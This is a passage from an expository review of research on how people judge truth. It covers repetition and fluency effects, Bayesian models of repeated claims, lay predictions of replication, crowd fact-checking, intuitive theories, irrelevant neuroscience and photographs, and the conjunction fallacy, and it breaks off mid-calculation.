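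Unkelbach concludes that the ordinary effect occurs because people learn that fluency and truth tend to go together. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, similarly found that fluency's effect on truth judgments depends on how successful relying on it has been before. But the fact that people can learn a reversed relationship does not prove that they learned the original one. Reber and Unkelbach mention that evolution may have built in a tendency to treat fluency as a sign of truth, and training could override such a tendency too.

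The training was also far easier to learn from than ordinary life. Ease of processing always went with truth or always with falsehood, and participants could tell at once which statements were true. In a technical subject, people seldom find out whether the claims they have heard were true, so they have little chance to learn that familiarity is a poor sign of truth there. They may instead keep trusting familiar claims because doing so served them well in other subjects.

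People may also take repetition itself as a sign of truth, apart from how easy a repeated statement feels to process. In *Truth by repetition… without repetition*, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach report two experiments with 468 people, who were told that some statements were repeats when they had not seen them before. Participants rated these statements as truer than statements labelled as new. Real repetition had a larger effect, so the label did not account for the whole effect of repetition.

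People can also interpret ease differently depending on the question they are asked. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020) showed people 20 statements and then asked them about those and 20 new ones. In two experiments, with 49 and 152 people, they asked whether each statement had previously been used as fake news on social media. In another, with 200 people, they asked half whether each statement was true and the other half whether it was false.

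| Question | "Yes" for repeated statements | "Yes" for new statements |
|---|---|---|
| Used as fake news? (49 people) | 52% | 42% |
| Used as fake news? (152 people) | 56% | 41% |
| True? | 69% | 51% |
| False? | 40% | 48% |

Corneille and colleagues use these results to rule out two other explanations. If ease only made statements more pleasant, it should not make people more likely to apply a negative label such as "fake news". If ease made people say "yes" to any question, they should also have said "yes" more often when asked whether repeated statements were false. They conclude that people interpret ease according to the setting, as a sign of truth in general but of fakery on social media.

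A simpler explanation is possible because the question was whether a statement had *previously* appeared as fake news. People who find a statement familiar may think it more likely to have appeared anywhere, including in fake news. The experiment with a question about falsehood did not mention social media or earlier use, so it does not rule out this explanation.

Suspicion did not make people more accurate, either, because repetition made them more likely to answer "fake news" for true statements as well as false ones. Corneille and colleagues say they studied how people interpret repetition, not whether it is a valid cue. They cite a large Twitter study by Vosoughi and colleagues in which false stories spread further and faster than true ones, but that study covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined. Corneille and colleagues know of no data on how much circulating information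 is true.

### The model of a credible source that makes mistakes

In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui offer a model in which it is rational to believe a repeated claim more than a new one. A source makes a series of claims, drawn from a stock of true claims and a stock of false ones. The source tends to tell the truth but sometimes makes errors. A listener hears some claims several times and others not at all, and has to estimate how likely each is to be true.

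A simplified version shows how this works. Let *r* be the number of times more likely the source is to make a particular true statement than a particular false one. Each time the listener hears a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by *r*:

odds after *n* hearings = starting odds × *r*ⁿ

If *r* is 2 and a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, the chance rises to 67% after one hearing, 80% after two, 89% after three and 94% after four. Repetition has this effect only if the source meets both conditions. If the source never made errors, one hearing would show that the claim was true, and repetition would add nothing. If the source were more likely to make a particular false statement than a particular true one, *r* would be below 1 and each repetition should lower belief in the claim.

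The gains in this example get smaller with each hearing, much like the gains in ratings in Hassan and Barber's experiments. Orchinik and colleagues say their full model also explains why people believe new statements less, because the source could have made those claims earlier and did not, which counts slightly against them. This explanation supplies the comparison between repeated and new claims that the 2010 argument lacks.

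The value of *r* depends on the number of possible false statements as well as on the source's honesty. Suppose that a source lies half the time, and that there are ten times as many possible false statements as true ones. Its lies are spread over ten times as many statements, so any particular true statement is ten times as likely to come up as any particular false one, and *r* is 10. Repetition would then be good evidence even from this source, for the same reason as with the guidebooks. But this assumes that the source draws its statements at random, and a propagandist who keeps repeating one falsehood does not. The multiplication also assumes that every hearing is a fresh report, not a copy of an earlier one.

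### Experiments with credible and unreliable sources

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* also reports a preregistered online experiment with 4,947 people that tested whether the illusory truth effect shrinks when most of what people see is false. The paper is a preprint, and no journal appears to have published it by October 2026. A poster by Orchinik and colleagues describes the design but reports 4,966 people.

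Participants first saw 16 news headlines and said whether they would like, comment on or share them. One group saw 12 true headlines and 4 false ones, and the other saw 4 true and 12 false. Both groups later rated their belief in 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Six were repeats, three true and three false, and the rest were new.

In the poster, the overall effect of repetition was 2.0 points, and it was 1.5 points smaller in the group that had seen mostly false headlines than in the other group. According to *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, most people who had seen mostly false headlines showed no illusory truth effect, and some used the opposite strategy of believing repeated headlines less. The paper also argues that response times, cognitive reflection scores and the headlines' prior plausibility fit the idea that people adjust rationally.

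The number of people who showed no effect adds little information beyond the average effect. Each person rated only 6 repeated headlines and 12 new ones. The reliability of one person's score would be about 0.4, based on Zajdler and Schnuerch's formula adapted to these numbers and the median γ they found in other experiments. If the average effect is close to zero, chance alone will leave many people's scores at or below zero.

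A more important limitation is that the experiment shows people adjusting their use of repetition to the general quality of the headlines they had seen, but does not show that the adjustment made them more accurate. In both groups, half of the repeated headlines were true. Of the 12 new headlines at test, 9 were true in the group that had seen mostly true headlines, and 3 were true in the other group. Repeated headlines were therefore less likely to be true than new ones in the first group, which showed the larger effect, and more likely to be true in the second. Participants had no way of knowing this, and it was reasonable for them to judge by the general quality of what they had seen.

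Another experiment used sources that people already knew. *Repetition Does Not Increase Belief in Claims From Distrusted Politicians*, also a preprint, reports that 2,484 American partisans saw real claims by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, with some claims repeated. Repetition did not raise belief in a claim when the participant distrusted the politician who made it. Unlike the mix of headlines, participants' trust was already in place before the experiment. People who distrust a politician probably also find his claims less plausible, so the experiment does not show whether distrust itself removed the effect.

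Repetition may also affect how credible a source seems, which makes credibility less useful as a safeguard. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) found in four preregistered experiments that people consider a source more credible when its statements are repeated. A listener who trusts a source partly because its claims sound familiar, and then trusts those claims because of the source, counts the same repetition twice.

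### Evidence that people do not adjust enough

In other experiments, people kept using fluency even when they had better evidence. In *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018) gave people advice on whether each statement was true. The advice stayed in view throughout and was labeled highly valid. Fluency still influenced the judgments in all four experiments, and its influence simply added to that of the advice.

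Under Bayes' theorem, fluency can still influence a judgment when strong evidence is available, but it should change the probability less. If fluency multiplies the odds of truth by 1.5, it raises a 50% chance to 60%, but a 90% chance only to 93%. If fluency raises people's judgments by the same amount whatever the advice, they give it too much weight when the advice is good. These experiments varied the evidence about individual statements, so they don't show whether people would rely less on fluency in an environment where it was misleading.

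Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, varied the mix of sources that people saw. They had 527 people read 60 statements about invented brands, most of them labelled as coming from advertising or from a scientific study. In one group, 20% of the statements were labelled as advertising and 60% as coming from studies, and in the other these shares were reversed. Participants then rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones. They rated the old statements as truer than the new ones, and the size of this difference did not vary significantly between the groups. The sample was large enough that the experiment would probably have detected even a fairly small difference between them.

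This conflicts with the headline experiment, but the two changed different things. Participants may not have taken a high share of advertising to mean a high share of falsehoods. Advertising is biased but not always false, and people who had merely read the statements did not later rate the advertising claims significantly lower than the other repeated ones. A more explicit message can have more effect. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) found a smaller illusory truth effect when people expected to encounter falsehoods.

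The materials may also explain part of the difference. People can often recognise a false news headline from what they know of politics, so they can notice when they are seeing many of them. They know nothing about an invented brand, so only the label gives them reason to think a claim might be unreliable. Non-experts are often in much the same position when they hear claims about a technical subject, except that those claims seldom come with a label.

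## The view that non-experts' sense of plausibility is informative

If most of what a person already believes about a subject is right, claims they find plausible should be true more often than claims they find implausible. For example, someone with no training in engineering can reject an advertisement for a car that runs on tap water. On this view, non-experts can also judge claims that specialists publish in journals, though less reliably.

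### Why surprising findings fail more often

Many scientific findings reach the public because a statistical test gave a significant result. How far to trust such a result depends partly on how likely the hypothesis was before the test. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, detecting 80% of the real effects (80% power) and getting a significant result in 5% of the tests where there is no effect (a 5% false-positive rate).

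| Hypotheses that are true | Significant results for true hypotheses | Significant results for false hypotheses | Significant results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 400 | 25 | 94% |

Bayes' theorem gives the general case:

P(true | significant) = power × prior / [power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior)]

where the prior is the share of such hypotheses that are true. A significant result multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, in both rows, but the odds start at 1 to 9 in the first and at 1 to 1 in the second. Stronger evidence can make up the difference. If researchers cut the false-positive rate to 0.5% and kept the same power, 95% of the significant results in the first row would be correct.

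A layperson who cannot assess the test may still be able to tell a likely hypothesis from an unlikely one. This ability matters more when research practice is poor. If selective reporting raised the false-positive rate to 20%, the share of correct results would fall to 31% in the first row and to 80% in the second. In a Social Science Space interview, *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), University of Amsterdam psychologists Suzanne Hoogeveen and Alexandra Sarafoglou argue that pressure to publish has favoured surprising results. They mention a study which reported that people became less religious after looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*, a result that failed to replicate.

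The calculation helps laypeople only if the hypotheses that surprise them really are less likely to be true.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, tested this with 27 prominent social-science studies, 14 of which had replicated when other researchers repeated them in two large projects. None of the 233 participants had a PhD in psychology. Just over half were first-year students in Amsterdam, and most of the others came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

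For each study, participants read a short plain-language description of the question, method and main finding. One finding was that people reported lower well-being after comparing themselves with someone others respected and liked. Participants predicted whether each finding would replicate and said how confident they were. The 123 people who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. Another 110 people also saw how strongly the original data supported each finding, in numbers and in words such as "moderate evidence", and they were right 67% of the time.

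Answering "yes" for every study would have been correct 52% of the time, so the sense of plausibility alone added about seven percentage points. Participants were too optimistic, but *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that an analysis separating their ability to tell the studies apart from their bias toward answering "yes" attributed their above-chance accuracy to that ability.

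In the interview, Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou say that laypeople expected around 75% of the findings to replicate. If that rough figure holds for the people who saw only descriptions, about 57% of the findings they expected to replicate did so, compared with about 36% of those they expected to fail. Their doubt was therefore more informative than their belief, which fits the researchers' suggestion that common sense can serve as a red flag, prompting scientists to collect more evidence before they accept a result.

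Participants' judgments were even more informative when they agreed. *Preprint*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, orders the studies by average confidence. Nine of the ten studies that participants most agreed would replicate did so, and all four that they most agreed would fail did fail. Participants were divided on the 13 in between, of which five replicated. Ten studies picked at random from the 27 would include nine or more successes only about 0.3% of the time. However, the researchers drew the boundaries between these groups after seeing the ratings, and the averages include people who had seen the strength of the evidence.

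Specialists did better. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers surveyed about the same two projects were right 86% and 67% of the time, though on a slightly different selection of studies. The statistical models in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) reached about 70%.

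Replication is also an imperfect measure of truth. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication of typical size often provide too little information for a definite conclusion. If some true findings failed to replicate by chance, a person who judged every finding's truth correctly would still have scored below 100%. The success rate among the 27 studies was at least ordinary. *Should We Trust Social Science Research?* (Stewart-Williams) describes a much larger project in which about 55% of 274 findings replicated.

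One objection to all such results is that people find a claim plausible because they have just heard it. WSJ Free Expression's *Social Science Has a Replication Problem* gives the example of research on the morale of American soldiers in the Second World War. Men from cities coped better than men from the countryside, which seems obvious because they were used to crowds. The opposite result would have seemed just as obvious, because men from the countryside were used to hardship. This effect may help explain why Hoogeveen's participants expected too many findings to replicate. It does not explain how they told the findings that replicated from those that did not, since they had heard the result of every study.

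### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Individual participants did only slightly better than chance, but the group was right about nearly all the studies on which it agreed. Averaging can produce this difference. One person may misread a description, while another remembers a misleading anecdote. If such errors are independent, some raise the average estimate and others lower it, so they mostly cancel.

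Suppose each person's rating of a claim contains an individual error with variance *e*² and an error with variance *s*² that everyone shares. For the average of *n* people,

error variance = *s*² + *e*²/*n*.

If individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and shared errors have a standard deviation of 10, a single rating is typically off by about 22 points, the average of 25 ratings by about 11, and the average of 1,000 by about 10. Adding more people cannot reduce the typical error below 10 points, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

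Shared errors do less harm when they affect all claims equally. If everyone overrates every claim by ten points, the crowd still ranks the claims correctly, and a researcher can correct for the bias. But if everyone overrates one false claim because it matches a common misconception, the crowd ranks that claim too high, and a researcher could mistake the crowd's agreement for evidence that the claim is true.

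### Crowds and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared crowds of laypeople with professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. This made the test harder than one with obviously true and false headlines. Three professionals researched each article for up to half an hour. The laypeople were 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk, who each rated 20 articles. They read only the headline and opening lines, though half of them also saw the publisher's name.

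The fact-checkers often disagreed, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62. Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of 12 laypeople, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, who did not know the publisher. This average had a correlation of 0.57 with the fact-checkers' average rating. With 22 laypeople who did know the publisher, the correlation was 0.66. The researchers conclude that a small crowd can match the performance of fact-checkers.

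That conclusion is somewhat generous, because an average of three fact-checkers' ratings contains less random error than one fact-checker's ratings, so other ratings tend to correlate with it more strongly. If all fact-checkers were equally reliable, a fourth's ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. The average rating of four journalists who checked the same articles correlated at 0.81 with the three fact-checkers' average. The crowd's performance came close to that of a single professional but not that of a group, which is still impressive for people who did no research.

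Allen and colleagues also calculated how often a crowd would rate a randomly chosen article that fact-checkers had called true above a randomly chosen one that they had not. Crowds of 26 would do so 83% of the time without the publisher's name and 86% of the time with it. The rate was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers agreed, and between 74% and 78% when they disagreed. Individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well, so the result gives a lone reader little reason to trust their own judgment.

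A larger body of research shows that individuals can also tell true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 effects from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and 298 of the 303 effects were in this direction. Among participants whose individual ratings were available, about 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news on average.

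When people made mistakes, they doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news. In the replication study, people erred in the other direction, toward optimism. People may generally trust science and distrust news. In both settings they could tell true from false to some extent, whether they leaned toward belief or doubt.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers chose the headlines. Most took false headlines from fact-checking websites, which select stories that someone already suspected. Three papers collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and in those, people were worse at telling true from false and erred toward believing too much. False news also tends to be more sensational, surprising or disgusting than true news. A reader who notices the tone can reject a false story without knowing anything about its subject, but this doesn't help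 with a false claim written like a textbook.

### Whether the ability extends to technical claims

The news studies contain some evidence from specialised fields. Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference between political news, news about COVID-19 and a mixed group that included health, cancer and science. Allen and colleagues cite work by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which laypeople's ratings of claims about scientific topics correlated highly with experts' ratings. Those claims came from topics on which experts largely agreed, and the public has often heard the experts' answer on such topics. Pfänder and Altay say they cannot rule out that earlier fact-checking had helped people recognise false news. In both cases people may have relied on what they had learned about the subject. Plausibility is supposed to work this way, but such knowledge would help less with a new or obscure claim.

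Wang and colleagues ran a harder test by removing the plain-language descriptions. They gave 405 Mechanical Turk workers the original abstracts and method sections of 89 psychology studies, of which 36 had replicated. About 50 workers estimated each study's chance of replicating. The workers seem to have taken the task seriously, since 92% of their answers to a factual question about the number of participants were correct.

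Their predictions were almost useless. The average estimate was above 50% for every one of the 89 studies, so the crowd in effect predicted that all of them would replicate, and about 40% did. The estimates also had no significant correlation with the outcomes (−0.18), which optimism alone would not explain. Individual estimates had a standard deviation of 19 points, so averaging 50 of them would reduce the random error to under three points and leave the error that people shared.

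Participants gave higher estimates to studies that they found easier to understand. Yet in cases where they said they understood a study clearly, it had replicated 32% of the time, compared with 52% in cases where they said they had no idea what it had found. This difference was not statistically significant across studies, so it does not prove that clear abstracts are a bad sign, but participants apparently relied on ease of understanding where it did not help them. They also gave lower estimates to surprising findings, as the argument from prior odds recommends. Surprise had no significant relation to the outcomes across studies, so this brought no measurable benefit.

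The two replication experiments differed in several ways, so the plain language may not explain the whole contrast. The 89 studies were harder to predict, and even researchers who answered surveys about the same project were right only 58% of the time. The students in Amsterdam may have been better at reading psychology. Formal scientific prose may also have impressed people. But 72% of Hoogeveen's participants said they understood all 27 descriptions, while only 26% of the answers in the later experiment reported a clear understanding of the abstract. People have to understand a claim before they can judge whether it fits what they know, and experts in the first experiment had made the claims much easier to understand.

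*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared beginners, nearly all of them undergraduates, with people experienced in evaluating research. Participants discussed in groups whether each claim would replicate and could revise their estimates. On the 29 claims with an adequate replication, the beginners were right 69% of the time and the experienced participants 61%. But 19 of the 29 claims had replicated, so predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. Neither group's estimates correlated significantly with the outcomes, although 29 claims are too few to detect a weak correlation. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the experienced group's judgments, and little evidence that either group could identify the unreliable claims.

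All these studies concern human behaviour, with which everyone has lifelong experience. A person who has envied a popular classmate knows something about social comparison. Few people have comparable experience of cell biology or turbine blades. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey about five cancer experiments in mice, none of which replicated. Experts who had published on similar topics correctly predicted whether the replication would find a significant effect in only 30% of cases. Five experiments are a very small sample, but they suggest that in some fields even specialists are poor at judging which findings will replicate.

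Allen and colleagues illustrate another limit with two pairs of statements. Nearly everyone can tell that "the earth is round" is true and "the earth is a cube" is false, but few people can tell whether the Pacific Ocean's maximum depth is 34,000 or 36,000 feet. The second figure is correct, but both fit equally well with what most people know about oceans. Many technical claims are like this, because the true and false versions differ only in a number, a material or the direction of a small effect. Asking more people about such claims helps only if some of them know the answer. And where everyday experience has given most people the same mistaken intuitive theory, as it can in physics, a larger crowd will give the wrong answer more consistently.

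## The view that plausibility misleads in technical subjects

A claim can sound right because it fits mistaken beliefs. Coats feel as if they produce heat, so a person who knows no physics may readily accept that they do, although a coat only slows the loss of the wearer's own heat. On this view, non-experts often rely on similarly mistaken beliefs when they judge technical claims.

Proponents of this view define plausibility as fit with what a person already believes. They argue that non-experts have few beliefs about a technical subject, and that most of these come from everyday experience. If these beliefs are a poor guide to the subject, a claim that fits them is hardly more likely to be true than one that does not.

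Critics can object that people who say a claim sounds right may be responding to more than its fit with their beliefs. *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind's Communication Evaluation Mechanisms* proposes that people readily accept claims consistent with their beliefs, but may also come to endorse conflicting claims backed by apparently authoritative sources. A non-expert who can recognise a good source might therefore judge well without knowing the subject. But people may also respond to things that have no bearing on truth, such as a photograph beside the claim.

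The second step may underrate what non-experts know. Most learned some science at school and remember some of what specialists have said in public. They also know things that apply in every field, for example that sellers exaggerate.

The last step is the most doubtful, because a few simple beliefs can still be mostly right. Laypeople did better than chance at predicting which social-science findings would replicate, although everyday experience probably helps more with human behaviour than with chemistry. The argument is stronger the more often experience and science disagree about the claims a person comes across. Someone who relies on experience alone will be right 90% of the time if the two agree on 90% of those claims, but will do no better than guessing if they agree on only half.

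### Unrelated cues and misleading cues

Plausibility can fail as a cue in two ways. Suppose a person hears 100 technical claims, of which 50 are true and 50 sound plausible, and believes only the plausible ones.

| | Plausible claims that are true | Implausible claims that are true | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility tracks truth | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 70% |
| Plausibility is unrelated to truth | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% |
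| Plausibility points the wrong way | 15 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30% |

A cue that points away from the truth does more harm to someone who trusts it than a cue unrelated to truth does. But it still carries information, whereas an unrelated cue can only be ignored once a person discovers that it is unrelated. Unkelbach's participants learned to use a misleading cue in reverse, though they had far clearer feedback than people usually get on technical claims.

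### Intuitive theories

An *intuitive theory* is a set of connected beliefs about nature that people form before they learn the science. In the intuitive theory of motion, an object keeps moving until its internal force runs out. In the intuitive theory of matter, only things one can see or touch are material, so air seems to be empty space.

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested whether intuitive theories persist after education. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements from ten fields as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", had the same answer in the intuitive and the scientific theory. For the other half, the two theories gave different answers. "Air is composed of matter" is scientifically true but intuitively false, and "ice is denser than water" is scientifically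 false but intuitively true.

| Field | Correct when intuition and science agree | Correct when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Physiology | 94% | 71% |
| Matter | 90% | 61% |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% |
| Average of all ten fields | 84% | 63% |

The students were less accurate in every field when intuition and science disagreed, and in mechanics and evolution they did no better than guessing. They were also 0.1 to 0.6 seconds slower, depending on the field, and the delay was statistically significant in eight of the ten fields. Their most common confidence rating was "100% certain". Shtulman and Valcarcel did not analyse confidence further, so it is unclear whether the students were less confident about the statements that misled them.

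A rough estimate of intuition's contribution assumes that each answer came from knowledge of the science, from intuition or from a guess. Intuition gives the right answer to every statement in the first half and the wrong answer to every statement in the second, so the 21-point gap is the share of answers that came from intuition. The remaining errors imply that about 32% were guesses and 47% came from knowledge. Although real answers surely mix these sources, the figures suggest that education had displaced much but not all of the intuitive theory.

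The result has held up well. *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2012) used a larger sample (150 students, according to Scientific American). Shtulman and Harrington (2016) report in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* that the 2012 study covered 50 concepts and found signs of conflict for 86% of them. They then gave the same statements to 104 new students and 48 older adults, including ten science professors.

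| Older adults | Loss of accuracy when intuition and science disagree | Extra time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-professors | 20 points | 0.72 seconds |
| Humanities professors | 13 points | 0.82 seconds |
| Science professors | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |

Scientific training reduced the errors considerably. The differences in extra time were not statistically significant, but with only ten science professors, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, also point out that the professors judged topics from optics to illness, so they were mostly working outside their own specialities. The delay therefore does not show that physicists hesitate over elementary physics.

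Shtulman and Young tried to reduce the conflict between intuition and science in students. In one experiment with 100 people, some saw scientific diagrams between the statements and others saw everyday photographs. In another, 138 people received a lesson that refuted common misconceptions. The diagrams and the lesson both made students more accurate on counterintuitive statements, but not faster. Students apparently still had to overcome the intuitive answer before giving the scientific one. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that ordinary speech and perception sustain such intuitions, since people talk of sunsets and warm coats, and the sun appears to cross the sky.

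Some of the scoring is debatable. The researchers count "Fire is composed of matter" as false, yet a flame contains hot gas, which is matter. A student who thinks of this will answer slowly and be marked wrong, even without a naive theory of fire. Such ambiguity could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that appears in all ten fields.

On the statements where science and intuition disagree, the intuitively plausible answer is wrong. Across all 200 statements, plausibility is unrelated to truth, since exactly half of the intuitively true ones are scientifically true. Both facts follow from how the researchers chose the statements, so the experiments don't measure how often intuition misleads people about the claims they normally hear. They do show that intuition can be wrong in the same direction for nearly everyone, and averaging many people's judgments does not remove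 a shared error of this kind.

These results are compatible with the advice to doubt surprising findings. Implausibility is a reasonable ground for doubting a surprising result from one study, because there is little evidence to outweigh its low prior odds. It is a poor ground for doubting that air has weight, a surprising claim supported by a great many measurements. However, non-experts often cannot tell which kind of claim they are hearing.

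### Irrelevant neuroscience

People with no intuition about a subject can still have a sense of what a good explanation sounds like. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested whether irrelevant information about the brain affects that sense. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation of this finding was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants read these explanations with an added remark that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

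*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of Weisberg and colleagues, who tested 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The remark about the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when the remark was included.

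The effect has replicated. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a mild but clear effect among laypeople. It was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they judged how convincing something was, and a person can find an explanation satisfying without believing it.

Väth and colleagues also ran two studies of their own. In the first, which took place in classes over more than a decade, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2.

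| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation and barely changed that of the bad one. Because this study used only one example, the result may reflect the wording more than the effect of neuroscience in general. The second study was preregistered and used all 18 of the original findings with 430 people, from those without a school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, Väth and colleagues found no sign that it raised ratings of bad explanations more than good ones. If it raises both equally, it makes people easier to satisfy but no worse at telling good explanations from bad.

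Researchers have found less evidence that brain pictures persuade readers. An early study reported that an image of a brain made an article's reasoning seem better. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, pooled their data with the original results and found little or no effect. Text about the brain seems to matter more than the picture.

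Length may contribute too. The 322 participants in the first study of *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found longer explanations more satisfying, but Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone could not account for the effect. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes preferences for explanations that name more causes or that add an empty label for what they are supposed to explain.

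The researchers in these experiments added the same neuroscience remark to good and bad explanations, so its presence was unrelated to quality. Outside the laboratory, someone who mentions brain circuits may well know more psychology than someone who does not. People may have learned to like such details for that reason, as they may have learned to trust fluency. But anyone can imitate the vocabulary, and non-experts are the least able to notice when it explains nothing.

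### Photographs that add no evidence

A photograph can raise belief in a claim without providing any evidence for it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities and gave them about three seconds to answer. Half judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". Some names appeared alone and others with a photograph of the person at work, such as a politician at a podium.

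Photographs made people more likely to answer "true" whichever claim they were judging. A picture might hold a real clue, such as an old-fashioned hairstyle, but no clue can support both "alive" and "dead". Newman and colleagues measured the change with a statistic for response bias,

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)],

where *h* and *f* are again the shares of true and false claims that people call "true", and *z* is the same conversion to the normal curve as in *d′*. Negative values mean a readiness to say "true". In the earlier example of repetition, *c* falls from 0 to −0.26.

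Short verbal descriptions of the photographs, listing details such as hair and occupation, had a similar effect in an experiment with 54 students, so the effect does not depend on people's trust in photographs as records of fact. Newman and colleagues think pictures and descriptions help people imagine the claim being true or find bits of apparent support for it. In a fourth experiment, 70 students judged trivia claims with or without a related photograph, such as a picture of macadamia nuts with the claim that macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Photographs raised belief in difficult statements, which people normally get right about half the time, but had no significant effect on easy ones.

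That contrast suggests people are most easily swayed by irrelevant material where they know least, but the evidence is mixed. Photographs had a significantly larger effect for unfamiliar names than for familiar ones in only one of the two experiments that compared them, and their effect did not differ significantly between hard and easy trivia.

Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, report several replications of the effect of photographs on belief, and found that it varies with the context in which people judge the claims. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that the effect lasts beyond the first few seconds. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) give the example that a picture of a thermometer would make the false claim that the liquid metal inside is magnesium more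 believable. They consider easier processing the best-supported explanation. Newman took part in most of this work, so it provides less independent confirmation than the number of papers suggests.

The photographs in these experiments are unrelated to whether a claim is true. They do not favour false claims over true ones, and would mislead people systematically only if people illustrated false claims more often than true ones.

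### Texts that are easy to understand

Science writing that is easy to follow can make readers more confident in their own judgment. In *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues gave people without medical training short texts that argued for medical claims in either easy or difficult language. Readers of the easy texts were more persuaded and relied more on their own ability to judge the claim. *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (Scharrer and colleagues, 2017) compared articles written for the public with articles written for experts. After reading the articles for the public, people agreed more with the claims, felt surer of their own judgment and were less inclined to turn to an expert.

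Ease of reading was unrelated to truth in these studies, because a writer can state a true or a false medical claim in simple words. Readers who agree more with easier texts are not necessarily making a mistake, since a reader who follows an argument has more reason to accept it than one who is lost. Their increased confidence is more worrying, because a popular article leaves out most of the competing findings and technical conditions that a specialist would weigh. Readers can understand every sentence and still lack what they need to evaluate the claim.

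In the replication studies, plain language seemed to help laypeople judge findings, but this result suggests that understanding a claim easily can also stop them from noticing how little they know.

### Added detail and the conjunction fallacy

Plausibility can also mislead people about claims they fully understand. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

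A technical example shows why the error is tempting. Suppose that among 1,000 hospitals, 100 will have a serious computer failure this year. Criminals will steal an employee's password at 50 of the hospitals, and 20 of those will also have a failure. Someone then compares two predictions about one hospital:

- Its computers will fail this year.
- Criminals will steal a password, and its computers will fail this year.

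The first has a probability of 100 in 1,000, or 10%. For the second,

P(theft and failure) = P(theft) × P(failure | theft) = 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02,

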